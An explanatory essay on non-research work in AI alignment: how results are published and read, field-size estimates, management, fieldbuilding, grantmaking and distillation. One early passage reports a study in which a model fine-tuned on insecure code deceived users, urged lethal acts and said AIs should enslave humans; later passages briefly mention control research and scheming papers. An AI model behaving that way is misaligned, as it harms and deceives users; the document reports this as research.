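# Non-research roles in AI alignment, and the explanation of technical work

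## How alignment research is produced, published and read

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what the people responsible for them want. A note in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives six definitions. Under Paul Christiano's, an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Joseph Carlsmith's is much stricter and requires that no physically possible input bring out unintended behaviour that stems from faulty objectives.

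"AI safety" is a broader term than "alignment", and its definition varies. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the technical side of the field every year, uses it for technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* includes any work that reduces catastrophic risk from AI, including policy work. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) objects that the definition AI companies use covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but mostly leaves out racial discrimination.

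Many people who work on alignment are non-research contributors, meaning that their main output is not new research. They run training programmes, keep projects on schedule, explain papers or talk to the public. Following a single result from start to finish helps show where they contribute.

### From private notes to use in a laboratory

In a 2025 study, for example, researchers fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) on a small set of examples of computer code with security holes. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. According to 80,000 Hours, it told users to do things that would kill them, deceived them, expressed admiration for Hitler and said that AIs should enslave humans.

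Outsiders rarely see the first stage of an alignment research project. Researchers keep notes, post charts in a chat channel and share a document for comment. Arb Research calls such documents "gdoc samizdat" and excludes them from its review, which it says mostly covers work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about. An idea can stay in a shared document for a long time because its author has moved on to the next experiment. The delay can end when a manager sets a deadline for a draft or a colleague offers to write one.

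The team then writes up the result, which means deciding exactly what it is claiming and explaining the set-up to people who were not involved. A sceptic will ask whether the insecure code caused the change or whether any fine-tuning would have done the same, so somebody has to run the comparison, and an engineer can do that. An outside reader who knows less than the authors can find the paragraph where the explanation fails. If no such reader sees the draft, that paragraph is published unchanged.

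The authors then release the work, though other people can delay this. At a company, a manager or a lawyer may have to approve the text. Authors who submit to a conference wait months for reviews, but most post a version online in the meantime.

Readers can draw different conclusions from the same result. 80,000 Hours notes that some people saw the insecure-code result as good news, arguing that if training on bad code gave a model bad objectives, training models to work well might incline them towards good ones. 80,000 Hours itself took the result as a sign of how little anyone understands about why these models behave as they do. Someone who learns of the finding from a summary gets whichever interpretation the summariser prefers, or both if the summariser is careful. This is one use for distillation, the reworking of research so that a chosen reader can understand and use it with less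 effort.

Once people have read a result, other researchers can build on it. In this case, Arb Research describes a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of further work. To repeat or extend an experiment, other teams need the training data, the code and enough computing time. Whoever tidies up and publishes the data and code saves every later team from rebuilding them. This example makes the system look better than it is, because a language model that praises Hitler after being trained on bad code will attract readers without much help. A subtle theoretical result may not, and it can stall at any of these stages.

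The last stage is use inside an AI company. Arb Research lists a training technique aimed at a closely related failure, in which mild misbehaviour makes a model more inclined towards all kinds of bad behaviour. Developers prompt the model to misbehave mildly during training, so that the mild misbehaviour does not spread. Before a company adopts such a technique, the people who run its training must hear of it, believe it works, and find time to test it on their own models. A colleague who can explain in a page what to change and what it might break may shorten this stage more than another experiment would.

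### Where the work appears, and why so little of it is in journals

Alignment researchers publish in four main places:

- arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Moderators check that a submission belongs there, but no referee judges whether it is right.
- Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where referees accept or reject full papers once a year.
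- The blogs and research pages of the AI companies, which publish on their own schedule and by their own standards.
- LessWrong, a public discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site where only approved members can post directly. Posts there range from finished papers to half-formed ideas, and readers vote and comment on them.

Academic journals play little part in alignment research, partly because machine learning researchers in general treat a conference paper as the final publication. Silva also describes an alignment community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and sources, and people at companies and non-profits do not need journal articles to get promoted. Companies also replace their models within months, so a paper that spends a year with a journal may describe a system nobody uses by the time it comes out.

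Nobody in alignment research has an editor's job. A journal editor can send a paper back because it is unreadable, and can commission a review article when a subject has become confusing. Conference referees mostly score papers and list their faults, and forum authors can publish whatever they like, in any state.

Conference papers are also an unrepresentative sample of the field's work. Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 it classified as safety research, 72% dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 dealt with deception and scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or control (getting useful work from an AI that may be trying to subvert its overseers),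 and two of those papers were about control.

Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks the field cites in its public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed output. The choice of venue probably explains some of this, because Silva counted only main-track conference papers and excluded preprints, workshop papers, company reports and forum posts. Arb Research, which does read preprints and forum posts, treats control as a separate research agenda, but a newcomer who read only conference proceedings would hardly know it existed.

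Forum posts get a kind of refereeing, in public and after publication. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), a LessWrong post, estimated the field's headcount. One reader noticed that the dataset listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40, and McAleese agreed that this was a mistake. Another reader, who remembered 2015, said that the figure of about 50 for that year was too high and that 30 at most would be nearer. McAleese agreed, and explained that he had used each organisation's present size for every year since its founding. A third reader asked how he had arrived at the staff numbers. He answered in the comments, so anyone who reads only the post will miss the explanation. Readers found real errors quickly, but somebody would still have to write a corrected, readable text.

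### The size of the field

According to 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. The 2025 figure comes largely from a post by McAleese, who estimated about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people at half time count as one), with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 300 in technical work and 100 in non-technical work.

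These numbers are rough, because McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published output and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. The curves he fitted to the data give growth of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. But his totals for non-technical staff rose from 100 to 500 in three years, which implies much faster growth of about 71% a year. He included more organisations the second time, so some of that rise probably comes from better counting.

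The true number is likely higher than 1,100. One commenter pointed out that McAleese had always revised past years' figures upwards, and thought he might be missing 50 to 100%. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* notes that the count includes only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety, and suggests a few thousand people. Two other figures also make 1,100 look low. Arb Research puts more than 500 full-time equivalents, "in some sense", on a single line of work, the routine correction of models by the companies' own training teams. 80,000 Hours also reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has nearly 1,000 former students in full-time AI safety jobs. If the whole field were 1,100 people, about nine in ten would have taken one small organisation's courses, so either the field is much larger or BlueDot counts jobs that McAleese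 does not.

Conference papers also show this growth. Silva found 34 safety papers at ten conferences in 2020, or 0.5% of those accepted, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The sharpest proportional increase came between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580. Keeping up with the 2025 papers would have meant reading three or four every day of the year.

Many newcomers enter through a research fellowship, a fixed-length programme, usually lasting some months, in which people early in their careers do a research project under an experienced mentor, often with a stipend. MATS, one of the best known, began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. 80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support the field, estimate that such programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026. That is more people than McAleese counted in the entire field a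 year earlier, and most of them will be writing up their own results and trying to read other people's.

### Who counts as a non-research contributor

McAleese divided people by subject, so his figure of 500 is not the number of non-research contributors. Someone who studies AI policy at a think tank, for example, counts as non-technical but does research all day. The definition of non-research contributors used here depends on a person's main output, and three borderline jobs show how well it works.

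A research engineer writes the software that experiments run on. An engineer who builds the training runs for a paper is a researcher, whatever their place in the author list, because the paper is the output of that work. An engineer who spends the year maintaining a computing cluster shared by a dozen teams is a non-research contributor, though the two may have the same job title.

A research manager helps researchers plan, finish and publish their projects without directing the science. The role counts as non-research because its output is other people's finished work, but the distinction isn't always clear in practice. 80,000 Hours says that a skilled researcher who moves into research management can use experience and judgment to "shape dozens of projects". A manager who shapes a project by picking the question and rewriting the experimental design is doing research.

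Literature reviewers are the hardest of the three to classify. Arb Research organised some 800 links for its review, spent about two hours on each entry, and admits that its reviewers are not specialists in almost any of the material. They ran no experiments and wanted to help people find their way around the field. By the definition, that is a non-research contribution, closely related to distillation. But a reviewer who pools the data from twenty studies and gets an estimate that none of them contained has found something new. Universities generally count both kinds of review as research publications, so an academic may well find the distinction odd.

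The value of this work depends partly on the field's bottleneck, which is the input that would raise the field's output most if a little more of it were added now. If ten finished experiments are waiting for the only person on a team who can write them up, the bottleneck is writing, and a second writer would get more results out this year than an eleventh experiment would. Writing can stop being the bottleneck once a few more writers have joined.

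The counterfactual effect of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's former students work in the field, but many of them would have joined it anyway. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with close to 100 careers. It presents the 10% as a cautious assumption, and the estimate of 100 depends entirely on it.

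## Management, operations and fieldbuilding

Research managers, operations staff, fellowship organisers, executives and grantmakers contribute to alignment through other people's work, as do BlueDot's seven staff, who run courses. Many of these jobs count as fieldbuilding, which means recruiting, training and connecting people for AI safety work and building the organisations they need. The roles overlap, and at an organisation of five people one person may hold several of them.

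### Research managers

A research manager works on other people's projects. According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, the job includes planning and overseeing projects, setting goals, motivating researchers, helping with logistics and reviewing papers. For a fellow on a three-month project, the manager might agree on Monday which experiment to run first, learn on Wednesday that the fellow has waited four days for access to a computing cluster, and mark up a draft on Friday. Without the manager, the fellow might have lost a week and had no time left to write up the work.

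The manager also saves the mentor time, which may matter more. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a lack of senior researchers who could supervise juniors was holding organisations back. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality drops, so even organisations with money to spend hire only people who need little supervision. If a manager takes over the planning and deadlines, the mentor can focus on the science and perhaps take on another junior. But a manager without a research background can't supply research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and scope a project sensibly, which MATS Research describes as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill.

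People who hire research managers disagree about how much research knowledge the job requires. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reported that Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, thinks project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well, and that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher. *Scaling organisations making AI go well* asks for some knowledge of the research, though less than the researchers have. In *AI safety is maturing* (2026), a set of interviews with people at AI safety organisations, one participant argued that a strong project manager without a research-adjacent background would struggle. Another said such a person could pick up the background in weeks and that seniority mattered more. A reader who had run a small AI safety group doubted this, saying it would take a lot of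 individual mentoring that probably nobody provides.

They may have different jobs in mind. Keeping twenty fellows on schedule requires little knowledge of machine learning, but telling a fellow that an experiment can't answer their question requires quite a lot.

### Operations leads

An operations lead builds the systems an organisation runs on. A chief operating officer sets up the management structure, hiring process and pay policy, and in a small team may personally run a hiring round or an event. Other staff or outside consultants almost always handle payroll and taxes. A chief of staff works for one leader, usually the chief executive. Some sit in on most of the leader's meetings and manage their inbox, while others take over whole projects. One chief of staff told 80,000 Hours that running an important hiring round and drafting public statements had been valuable mainly because it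 let the chief executive work on more urgent strategic questions.

One good head of operations might also let an organisation take on several more researchers, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring. Weak operations are easier to observe. A participant in *AI safety is maturing* had worked at a six-year-old organisation with no written record of how decisions had been made, and had to piece the history together by asking former staff. At another organisation, people with no operations background ran operations, and others had to correct their work.

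How much an operations lead must know about the field depends on the role. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* separates "hard ops", such as finance and law, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes and staff. An accountant from any industry can do the accounts, but soft ops usually require someone who already knows the field. According to 80,000 Hours, this is because a team that believes humanity could go extinct within ten years will set budgets and priorities differently from an ordinary charity, and a senior operator has to make such decisions when the leaders are away. Some experienced outsiders learn quickly, however. According to a participant in *AI safety is maturing*, one organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and within weeks that person had learned enough to greatly improve the organisation's efficiency.

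### Programme organisers

Programme organisers design and run fellowships, courses, workshops and conferences. Before a fellowship starts, they spend their time recruiting mentors, reading applications and matching people to projects. During the fellowship, they book rooms, arrange seminars and survey participants so that they can improve the next round.

Organisers probably have the most influence through selection. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and a few receive thousands of applications a round. Reviewers therefore have very little time for each application and inevitably turn away some good people more or less by chance. The review suggests some easy remedies. A rejection email could list similar programmes that are still open, and one programme could send applicants it narrowly rejects straight to the interview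 stage of another.

A fellowship also gives employers evidence that they can't easily get elsewhere. MATS Research found that the strongest hiring signal was having worked directly with the candidate, or an endorsement from a trusted colleague who had done so. Its interviewees gave little weight to general academic references because professors call all their students brilliant. It recommended, among other things, that every fellow leave with a structured assessment from their mentor, covering speed, independence and clarity of communication as well as research taste. Organisers can arrange these assessments without doing research themselves.

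Organisers need wide rather than deep knowledge. Someone who selects and trains newcomers has to know which skills employers will want in a year, and much of this is unwritten. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the road into AI safety fieldbuilding as "long and bumpy", even for its author, who had already organised a community in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The author needed a six-month fellowship with a mentor to make the move.

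### Founders and executives

An executive decides what an organisation will work on, finds the money and the people, and answers for the results. The job changes as the staff grows. 80,000 Hours knows of at least one non-profit that plans to grow from about 40 people to about 80 within a year, and habits that worked when everyone shared a room are unlikely to keep working at that size. Kidd says that someone who has managed and expanded a team of 30 or more could make a big difference even without much direct experience of AI.

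Founders create new employers. Most AI safety incubators and funders want founders with some credibility, which *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues usually comes from a research career. So researchers end up running organisations, although being good at research does not make someone good at management or strategy. People in other fields compete to become chief executives because the job brings more money and status, but an AI safety researcher often gets as much of both with less risk.

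The review found no solid evidence that founders are in short supply. Every post it found on the subject relied on anecdote, and it identified no incubator that had published figures on a lack of promising applicants. It gives a rough guess that a few tens of AI safety organisations are started each year. A shortage of leaders would be hard to see in any case, because a researcher may take over out of duty when a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, leaving no vacancy to count.

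### Grantmakers

Grantmakers decide which projects a donor funds, or advise the donor on that decision. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2026) describes this work at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder. Staff there assess applications and often reshape them, renew and enlarge grants to organisations that have done well, and recruit founders to fill gaps they find in the field. Recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar than the other work. In one week, a grantmaker might argue with an applicant about a budget, write a recommendation for a renewal and interview several possible founders.

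Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Julian Hazell, who used to work there, estimates that the world has 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers. The dollar figures are weak evidence of a grantmaker's counterfactual effect, since much of the money might have gone to the same places a little later. Muehlhauser responds that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

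The blogger Scott Alexander was not convinced, and in a comment on the post he named five organisations that he thought could put another $10 million to good use. He also asked why Coefficient Giving could not do the same as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want to depend less on his employer, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard. He said that still others had recently received grants or were waiting in the queue, and that his team lacked the time to look at them, which is the only one of these reasons that reflects a shortage of grantmakers.

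Another reader divided an estimated 1,400 people in the field by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, which did not look like an impossible load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the calculation should use everyone who could be working on AI safety with funding. The reader was unconvinced, because almost anyone could count as a potential recruit.

Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had limited its spending. But when his team looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones ready to fund. Another grantmaker would therefore have added little by reading applications, but might have added a lot by looking for founders.

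Muehlhauser says that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, and names four such hires who directed large sums in their first eighteen months. Young recruits need experienced managers, however, so Coefficient Giving can hire only a limited number of them. 80,000 Hours has instead advised people to gain expertise in a field before making grants in it.

### How strong is the evidence of a shortage?

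About 2,000 people are expected to be research fellows in 2026. Kairos and Constellation estimate that only around 300 will train in non-research fellowships that year, according to 80,000 Hours. The 300 include trainee journalists, political staff and entrepreneurs, so even fewer are learning to manage researchers or run an office. Kairos runs the Pathfinder Fellowship for fieldbuilders who organise university AI safety groups, but most participants so far have gone on to research roles.

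These figures cover training places and don't show how many jobs are available afterwards. In McAleese's count for 2025, there were six technical staff for every five non-technical staff. This suggests that jobs are much more evenly split than training places, although many of the non-technical staff do policy research.

IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month fellowship. While it was choosing among them, it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship and heard from only a few qualified people. The first figure includes all applicants and the second only those who passed a screen, so the contrast is less stark than it sounds. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, openings for generalists often seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations.

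Kidd thinks that research management is a substantial bottleneck for technical AI safety, and that the field also lacks executives, founders, fieldbuilders and communicators. His explanation is that people who care about AI safety generally want to do the research themselves. Several surveys and sets of interviews from 2025 and 2026 point the same way, with qualifications:

- 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) drew on 38 people running leading organisations. They had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, but also people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI. The published summary does not say how many gave each answer.
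- BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. That applied to engineers as well as to support staff.
- *AI safety is maturing* approached about 20 organisations and used evidence from eight interviews. A participant who matches candidates to jobs said that about half the roles were close to operations. The head of one small, established research organisation said that hiring such people was not among its main problems, having just filled an operations post through a personal referral.
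- *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* examined three years of advertisements on 80,000 Hours' job board. For leadership posts, employers most wanted management skills combined with operations, strategy or policy, and research skills mattered little.

The sources are less independent than their number suggests. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that most of the material it found came from a handful of people, especially Kidd and MATS, with Coefficient Giving's staff supplying much of the material on grantmaking. Nearly all the sources are also recruiting. 80,000 Hours runs a job board and a headhunting service, Kairos and Constellation published their estimate while advertising a residency for generalists, and Muehlhauser's post is a job advertisement. Recruiters are well placed to know which roles are hard to fill, but they also benefit when more people apply.

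Employers' behaviour is better evidence. Coefficient Giving extended a deadline because it had too few applications, and Muehlhauser says it routinely hires fewer people than it planned to. One angry commenter suspected that it only wanted a more impressive rejection rate. Pay is harder to interpret. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) advertised one headhunting job in London at £93,000 to £109,000 and another, running its database of candidates, at £112,000 to £130,000. Those are high salaries for a non-profit, but two posts at one employer can't show whether pay is rising. According to 80,000 Hours, the median technical job still pays more than the median fieldbuilding job. If support staff were much scarcer than technical staff, that gap would probably close, unless grant-funded employers are slow to raise salaries.

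A post can also be hard to fill because of how the employer searches for candidates. Roughly half the people hired through 80,000 Hours' searches had never been in its database. *New talent is coming to AI safety* collected accounts from 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience, who described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claimed that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the community. When a reader questioned this, the author conceded that such people exist but said they are very hard to find. Another reader disagreed, noting that the environmental, labour and religious movements had been building their own fields for decades, and suggested that employers might be looking in the wrong places.

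Together, these sources make a fair case that AI safety lacks experienced people who also know the field. They offer much less evidence on whether a research manager would add more than a senior researcher would, since an employer's report that a vacancy is hard to fill doesn't measure how much work would get done if someone filled it. MATS Research's interviews suggest that senior researchers are at least as scarce as research managers.

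### The multiplier argument, with BlueDot's numbers

The main argument for taking one of these jobs is that someone who makes ten other people more productive can achieve more than someone who works alone. 80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot, which has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. The table shows how many of its nearly 1,000 former students' careers can be credited to BlueDot under the 10% rise that 80,000 Hours assumes, and under smaller rises.

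| Assumed rise in each person's chance of joining | Careers credited to BlueDot | Careers per member of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 100 | about 14 |
| 1% | about 10 | about 1.4 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

"10% more likely" could also mean a relative increase, such as from a 50% chance to 55%. About 909 of the 1,000 would then have joined anyway and BlueDot would be responsible for the other 91, so the two readings give similar results. The estimate depends far more on which group the increase applies to. If the courses had raised the chances of all 7,000 people by ten percentage points, they would account for 700 careers. 80,000 Hours more cautiously counts only people who already have jobs.

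Suppose each of the seven staff would otherwise have had one ordinary career in research or policy. BlueDot then has a net benefit if it is responsible for more than seven careers, which takes a rise of only 0.7%. The argument therefore holds even if 10% is several times too high. But if the staff would have been twice as productive as their average student, the threshold doubles to 1.4%, and the 1% row falls below it. The calculation overstates BlueDot's advantage by leaving out facilitators who teach its courses without being on its staff, and former students who will later leave the field, but understates it by leaving out students who will join later. 80,000 Hours acknowledges all of these and still thinks 100 is a reasonable approximation.

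A BlueDot graduate who takes a job adds nothing to the field if an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken it. 80,000 Hours replies that the best candidate is often much better than the second best, and that organisations sometimes hire nobody when the right person doesn't apply. This is more convincing for senior posts than for junior ones, and 80,000 Hours does not say which kind BlueDot's graduates hold. The same success can also be counted more than once, since someone who took a BlueDot course, went on to MATS and spoke to a careers adviser can appear in the records of all three.

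Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a particular fieldbuilding project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. This is some evidence that such projects have an effect, but it comes only from people who joined the field, and they can't know what they would have done otherwise. A course with more good applicants than places could learn more by choosing among the borderline ones by lottery and, a few years later, comparing the jobs of those it admitted with the jobs of those it turned away.

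Fieldbuilders' leverage also magnifies their mistakes. 80,000 Hours accepts that they can steer people away from better work, put off capable newcomers, or bring in people who do harm. It thinks these outcomes are much rarer than good ones, because most programmes help people think about their options and people tend to notice advice that doesn't suit them. This is an impression not based on measurement, and it admits that people who never joined are hard to survey.

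Some critics go further and say that the field has done more harm than good, for instance by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its progress. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post said that Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI looks fairly terrible in hindsight. 80,000 Hours replies that someone who thinks most safety work is harmful has a valid reason to avoid fieldbuilding, but could instead build up the part they consider useful. This helps an individual decide what to do but doesn't settle whether the field has sped up AI. If it has, recruiting more people adds to the harm.

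### Leaving research for support work

A researcher considering research management can make a similar calculation. An average researcher who moves to managing ten other average researchers has to raise each one's output by 10% to replace their own. A researcher who is twice as productive as average has to raise it by 20%. That may be easy with juniors who often get stuck and impossible with a team that already works well. 80,000 Hours argues for such moves but doesn't estimate how much a manager raises a team's output.

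Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks that many of the people larger organisations hire for technical or policy work could found or join fieldbuilding organisations instead and have more impact. Her claim is about people whose place another good candidate would have taken. It doesn't apply to senior researchers who set a team's direction, and they may already be doing fieldbuilding in their current jobs, as an academic can by training dozens of students.

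The personal drawbacks of fieldbuilding mostly affect career prospects. 80,000 Hours says that it offers weaker career capital, meaning the skills, reputation and contacts that help someone get later jobs. Employers outside AI safety understand a published paper better than a well-run fellowship, and fieldbuilders often get less training from experienced colleagues. But they meet many people, find out quickly whether a project works, and can rise fast in a small organisation. 80,000 Hours adds that many senior staff in AI safety began as fieldbuilders, although this leaves out the fieldbuilders who did not reach senior roles.

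Automation may change how research and management compare as careers. 80,000 Hours expects AI to take over social and entrepreneurial work later than most other tasks. The organisations that MATS Research interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with judgment who can direct AI systems and deal with other people. A junior researcher who mainly runs other people's experiments therefore has more reason to consider management than one who is good at choosing which experiments to run.

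80,000 Hours finds that people generally move from direct work into fieldbuilding more easily than the other way. This is a reason for an undecided researcher to try fieldbuilding part-time first, by mentoring on a fellowship or organising a single workshop.

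## What distillation is and how it is done

Research managers and fieldbuilders help other people produce results, whereas distillers start from a result that already exists and make it easier to understand and use. (Machine-learning engineers also use "distillation" for training one model on another's outputs, which is unrelated.)

### Research debt

Alignment researchers took the idea mainly from *Research Debt* (2017), an essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter in Distill, the online machine-learning journal that Olah founded. Olah and Carter compare learning a research subject to climbing a mountain that every generation makes a little taller. People expect the climb to be hard, but really good tutorials, reviews and textbooks would make it much easier, like paths and staircases up the mountain. They call this missing work research debt, by analogy with the technical debt that programmers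 accumulate when they write software quickly and leave it hard to change.

The missing work is what Olah and Carter call interpretive labour, the effort needed to get an idea across. An explainer can do most of it once, or do little and leave each reader to repeat it, which takes far more effort in total when there are many readers. The debt also includes ideas that nobody has properly thought through in public. Olah and Carter note that some researchers have a much more developed version of an idea than the one they have shared, often because the better version is hard to publish.

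They list four forms of research debt, and alignment has examples of all of them:

- Poor exposition means that an important idea has no good explanation, so every reader has to struggle with it. Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn about a world too complicated for it to model exactly, is one example. A commenter on John Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* (2022), a post by an alignment researcher asking for more people to do this work, had given up on the posts that set the theory out. Enough other people had apparently done the same for somebody to advertise a job explaining it.
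- Undigested ideas are still rough because nobody has found the right analogies, terms or ways of thinking about them. In *Subdivisions for useful distillations*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant described the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* as a distillation of ideas that many alignment researchers were already using. The paper is about trained models that may end up pursuing objectives of their own. A newcomer replied that its sentences had been heavy going at first and became much easier months later, so some of the digesting was still left to the reader.
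- Bad abstractions and notation survive because researchers get stuck with the first version anyone thought of. Olah and Carter's example from physics is that an object with extra electrons has a negative charge. In Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), one symbol stands for a single set of variables in one model and for a whole series of them in another, and Wentworth has to warn readers not to confuse them.
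- Noise is the flood of papers that nobody can easily filter. The rapid growth in conference papers that Silva found gives some idea of it. Olah and Carter think that experts experience research debt mainly in this form.

The comparison with debt is imperfect because a borrower owes money whatever happens, while an unexplained result does no harm if nobody ever needs it. Olah and Carter also give no way to measure research debt, so a distiller can't use the idea to decide which result to explain first.

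### How distillation differs from other kinds of text

Distillation overlaps with several familiar kinds of writing. The table compares typical cases.

| Kind of text | What it gives the reader | How a distillation differs |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | The main claims in a paragraph, for people deciding whether to read on | It explains why the claims hold |
| Summary | The content of a text in fewer words | It may change the order, terms and examples, and may be longer than the original |
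| Literature review | A guide to many works and how they relate | It goes deeply into one result or a few related ones |
| Tutorial | Practice in a skill, usually through exercises | It aims at understanding a particular result |
| Popular science | A general idea of the subject, for people who won't work on it | Its reader should be able to use the result |
| Original research | A new claim, with support for it | It explains a claim that somebody has already made |

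Even people who write distillations sometimes think an abstract might be enough. In the comments on a LessWrong post by gwern, a reader asked for a summary, and another person wondered why the abstract wouldn't do. The reader admitted that it might, but generally wanted two things from a distillation that few abstracts provide. One was a short version with the assumptions spelt out and a few examples, for people without time to read the whole post. The other was a page to come back to after reading, with a marker for each main concept and everything visible at once.

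Distillation also differs from teaching, although both require understanding where learners go wrong. A teacher can answer questions and change course when students look confused. A participant in the discussion of *How to get people to produce more great exposition* pointed out that a written explanation has to be enough on its own. So a distiller must predict the confusion or find it by testing drafts.

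### The dispute over the word

One commenter on *Call For Distillers* would have preferred the word "pedagogy" to "distillation". Distilling a liquid leaves a concentrated essence, and the written equivalent would be a dense proof with hardly any English. Readers usually need that proof expanded with examples, diagrams and stories, and explained several times from different angles. Another commenter suggested "dilution and blending", because they could often describe the core of an idea in a few sentences, but the steps between those sentences were too large for the reader.

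Others defended "distillation" because the distiller boils off jargon and specialist knowledge and leaves the main ideas. One objected that "pedagogy" is too broad, since it also covers how long a lecture should run before a break. Several people proposed "explainer". One asked why alignment needed a special term when other fields just use "writing", "teaching" and "explaining".

Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) proposes "cognitive compilers", by analogy with the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. The analogy is useful in one way, because a distiller must preserve the meaning of a result just as a compiler must preserve what a program does. Unlike a compiler, though, a distiller has to understand what the result is for.

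Some commenters made a more serious objection, that distilling isn't separate from research. One argued that researchers also read things, feel confused and later feel less confused, but may not write down how it happened. Somebody who tries to explain a paper may also discover that it is wrong, which is original research. Another commenter thought that the distinction suits mathematics, where a badly written theorem can still be correct. Much alignment work is instead a long argument across blogs, papers and talks, full of objections and retractions, and clarifying a point is part of the argument. *Research debt, double distilled* (2017), a response to Olah and Carter, treats going back and forth over known territory as a valid route to original research.

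These objections show that one person can do both kinds of work in the same afternoon. The distinction is still useful, because a distiller can succeed without finding anything new, which a researcher usually can't. The two kinds of work are much harder to tell apart for conceptual arguments than for theorems.

### One idea in four versions

In his 2022 post, Wentworth asked what makes "pencil" a good concept. He answered that the world contains many pencils, and each carries information about pencils in general. Someone who learns from a few pencils that they are usually wood with a graphite core can apply this to the rest. On this view, a good abstraction is information that appears redundantly in many places. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a more recent formal version of this idea.

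Let X₁, …, Xₙ be measurements of different parts of the world. A variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets both of these conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)
- Redundancy: H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Mediation means that the measurements are independent of one another once you know Λ. H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the uncertainty that remains about Λ when you know only Xᵢ, so redundancy means that each measurement is enough, or nearly enough, to work out Λ. In the exact case ε is zero. (Wentworth and Lorell also allow a small error in mediation.)

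A reader who knows probability theory can test a proposed abstraction against these conditions or prove theorems with them, but won't learn from the two formulas why anyone wanted such a definition. Most other readers can do nothing with them. A two-sentence summary will reach more people:

> You can learn some facts about the world by looking at any one of many separate parts of it. Once you know such a fact, looking at one part teaches you nothing more about the others, so the fact is a good basis for a concept.

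Somebody who has read this can recognise the idea in conversation and decide whether to find out more. Asked whether some new quantity qualifies, they would mostly be guessing. A distillation for a reader with school physics might use Wentworth's example of a gear:

> A steel gear ten centimetres across turns 1,000 times a minute. A cube of metal at its rim, about 60 nanometres along each side, contains some 16 million atoms, each jittering at around 200 metres a second in a random direction. When you average all the atoms, the jitter almost cancels out and leaves the rim's speed of 5 metres a second, from which you can work out how fast the whole gear is turning to within about 1%. Another cube on the far side of the rim gives nearly the same answer. If you lost your measurements of the first cube, you could still work out its overall speed from the far one, but not how its individual atoms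 were jittering. So you can find the gear's speed in many places, but the jitter of a particular atom in only one small neighbourhood. Once you know the gear's speed, measuring one cube gives you no more information about a distant one. That is why engineers have a name for the speed of a gear but not for the motion of one of its atoms. A stirred cup of tea has no such number, because the liquid near the wall turns more slowly than the liquid further in, so you can't work out how all the rest is moving from one drop.

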